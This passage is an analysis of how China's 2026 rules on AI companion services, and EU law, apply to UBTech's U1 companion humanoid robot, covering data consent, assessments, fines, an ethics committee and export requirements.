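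The Measures limit intimacy with adults less strictly than UBTech's public position does. Article 8 bans obscene and pornographic content, so a U1 may not produce erotic talk even if its adult owner asks for it. But the Measures do not prevent an adult from having a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend, so UBTech's insistence that the U1 is neither is a choice about image rather than a legal requirement. The Measures also do not regulate the robot's figure or clothes, which drew much of the criticism.

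### Conversations and training data

Article 16 entitles users to copy and delete their past interactions, such as chat records. It does not mention the notes and personality descriptions that software derives from those records, so a company might delete a conversation but keep what it inferred about the user. A company also needs the user's clear consent to pass interaction data to another company, unless a law provides otherwise. This requirement would matter if the U1 used an outside cloud provider, as UBTech's cheaper talking device does.

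Chinese privacy law requires separate consent to train a model on conversations containing sensitive personal information, which includes biometric, medical and financial details. A user's remark about her cancer would qualify, and a recording that identifies her by her voice might, but a remark about soup normally would not. Tan Min's plan to learn from real interactions is legal if UBTech gets this consent or removes the sensitive material. Removing it is difficult when people are talking about their troubles.

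UBTech's other source of training data, simulated people, avoids most of the privacy problem. But Article 11 requires companies to assess the safety of synthetic data that they use to train models or improve key abilities.

### Assessments and penalties

A company must carry out a security assessment and send the report to its provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion service or adds related functions, or when its service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The U1's 13,361 orders are far below those thresholds, but a new service needs an assessment whatever its size. The report has to cover training data, crisis response and the protection of children and older people, so UBTech should have had to tell officials much of what it has not told customers. The Measures do not require it to publish the report.

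App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and registered its algorithm. They can remove an app that breaks the rules. UBTech's buyers use the UWORLD app, so an app store could put pressure on the company without anyone inspecting a robot.

The fines under these rules are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, less than the price of a U1 Lite. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, slightly more than the price of a Pro. Regulators can also stop the service, which would cost UBTech far more. If another law sets a penalty for the violation, that law applies instead. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue for serious violations. For UBTech, that would be about 100 million yuan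 based on its 2025 revenue.

The rules still lack much of their detail. On the day they took effect, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for more specific supervision and supporting standards, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026). Such standards could define continuous use of a robot, for example.

### What changed from the draft

The December draft was broader than the final text, which concentrates on continuing emotional relationships. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could place heavy new burdens on makers of chatbots as well as companions.

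| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products or services for emotional interaction | Services for continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions |
| User states a plan for suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and informs a contact |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | Ban dropped; warnings and help required |
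| Under-18s | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners |
| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

These changes mostly help UBTech. It no longer needs staff who can take over an owner's private conversations at any hour. That protects the owner's privacy, but a trained person would probably handle a suicidal user better than a language model. UBTech can also offer replicas to older people and has more freedom to learn from everyday conversations. The stricter rule for minors affects it little, because it had decided to sell only to adults.

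### Huxiu's check

In July, the Chinese business site Huxiu checked whether UBTech was ready for the rules. *“优必选们”急需打补丁* (陈玉立, 2026) reports that UBTech's JD.com shop answered "none" when asked about a minors' mode, and said it would "need to confirm" whether users could delete past interaction data. Huxiu also searched the shop's product pages and the news and investor pages of UBTech's Chinese website, and found no explanation of how the company protects minors or manages interaction data. The published terms of UBTech's sustainability committee did not mention governing robot products.

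The answer about minors is more serious. If it was correct and remained so after 15 July, UBTech appears to have breached Article 14 once it was offering the service. The shop's staff may only have been badly informed about deletion, since UBTech says in its launch release that users can view, export and delete their data, but a buyer still needs to know how.

Huxiu published its article on 17 July, but its findings come from a check on 13 July 2026, two days before the Measures took effect, so they do not prove a violation. One summary of the article wrongly gives 2025 as the year the Measures took effect, and another wrongly dates the check to 2024.

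Li Yong, a former finance researcher whom Huxiu interviewed, went further, arguing that a company does not comply if it has the required functions but fails to publicise them. That claim is too broad, because the Measures require particular notices to users and a working complaints channel, but no general public statement of compliance. Li is more persuasive on the practical point that parents cannot judge a robot before buying it if they cannot find out how it treats children.

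As of early December 2026, UBTech was not known to have replied publicly to these findings. The company could settle the main questions by explaining on one page of its shop what the robot does when a child speaks to it and how owners can delete their records.

### The industry appeal of 4 July

Four days after the launch, two industry bodies published an appeal on companion humanoids. One was a Chinese association for humanoid robots, 中国人形机器人百人会. The other was the China Machinery Industry Federation according to 澎湃新闻, or the federation's robot branch according to RFID世界网. The two bodies opposed sexually suggestive marketing and misleading claims that a robot can replace human company. They wrote that companion robots should only supplement real relationships.

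UBTech endorsed the appeal the same day and promised to apply its principles at every stage, from research and design to advertising and sales. The appeal is voluntary, and the company faces no penalty under the appeal if it breaks that promise.

If UBTech took the appeal seriously, its later advertisements should show less romance than its June ones and more of the ordinary uses it emphasises, such as providing company for an older parent. RFID世界网 suggested that recent policies, including the Measures and the appeal, had changed UBTech's attitude to sexual themes. But the appeal cannot fully explain the company's position, because UBTech had already stressed on launch day that the robot had no sexual function.

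### The ethics committee

UBTech announced its AI and robotics ethics committee at the launch on 30 June. The committee is meant to review the ethics of the company's work, assess risks and supervise products over time. UBTech also appointed Yan Jianguo, a legal expert and member of China's national legislature, to head a panel of legal advisers under the committee. According to Luo, UBTech hopes outside experts will review its technology and products independently. Yan acknowledged that regulating humanoids within the law was new "for us" too.

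顾 called the committee hasty. UBTech had begun publicly recruiting outside advisers only a week before the launch, and 顾 thought the announcement amounted to an admission that the product raised ethical problems. The criticism of the timing is fair, because the presale had opened on 2 June, four weeks earlier, and the new committee cannot have reviewed the robot's appearance or advertising before customers began paying deposits.

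Tan Min said UBTech was the first company in its industry to start building a system of ethical governance. 罗 dates the start to 2023 and reports that UBTech also took part in discussions on the EU's AI Act and in early work on China's ethics-review rules. If UBTech reviewed the U1 under its own system, publishing the result would be a good answer to its critics.

The committee was probably also less voluntary than it sounded at the launch. Ten Chinese government departments brought in new rules on AI ethics review on 2 April 2026 (段, 王 and colleagues, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 2026). The rules oblige companies whose AI raises ethical risks to set up a committee (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). China's general rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, already called for committees in sensitive areas of AI research.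 These committees must have at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation.

Yan is the only person UBTech has named, and he leads the advisers rather than the committee itself. Reports from the launch mention no power to delay a sale or publish a dissenting opinion. Without such powers, the committee can warn managers about a problem, but managers can ignore the warning. UBTech could show that the committee has influence by publishing one decision that cost the company money, such as refusing to make a robot of a romance-game character.

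### Selling the U1 in Europe

UBTech plans to begin exports in 2027. In the European Union, the robot's emotion reading would face stricter rules than in China. The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and generally treats software that does this as high-risk. The definition excludes programs that judge mood only from a person's words, but it would cover the U1, which also uses the face and voice.

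The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, allow human oversight and state its accuracy in the instructions. UBTech would therefore have to explain how it measured its 90 per cent figure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the first exports might arrive before the duties apply.

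The Act already bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A hotel in Paris could not let an Ultra at its reception desk monitor the staff's moods. It could let the robot read guests' emotions, but would have to tell them. Private owners do not have to tell their visitors.

Since August 2026, the EU has required makers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. UBTech would struggle to rely on that exception because it advertises how human its robot looks. The fine for breaking this rule can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro figure is about 600 times the largest fine in the Interim Measures.

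The U1's body must also meet safety rules. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe and a company based in the EU to take responsibility for each imported model. Equipment with Wi-Fi must also meet requirements on electrical safety, radio interference and cybersecurity. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, would probably cover an Ultra that walks among people at work. UBTech would then have to assess dangers such as falls, collisions and trapped fingers. The Pro avoids most of these dangers, but it still has a battery and a charger. A robotics worker told Zhejiang Daily that the U1's casing tends to get hot while charging. A European importer would want to test this because people might hug the robot while it is plugged in.

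From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. A European who bought a U1 after that date would have a right to security updates, but the Act would not require UBTech to keep the robot's conversation server running.
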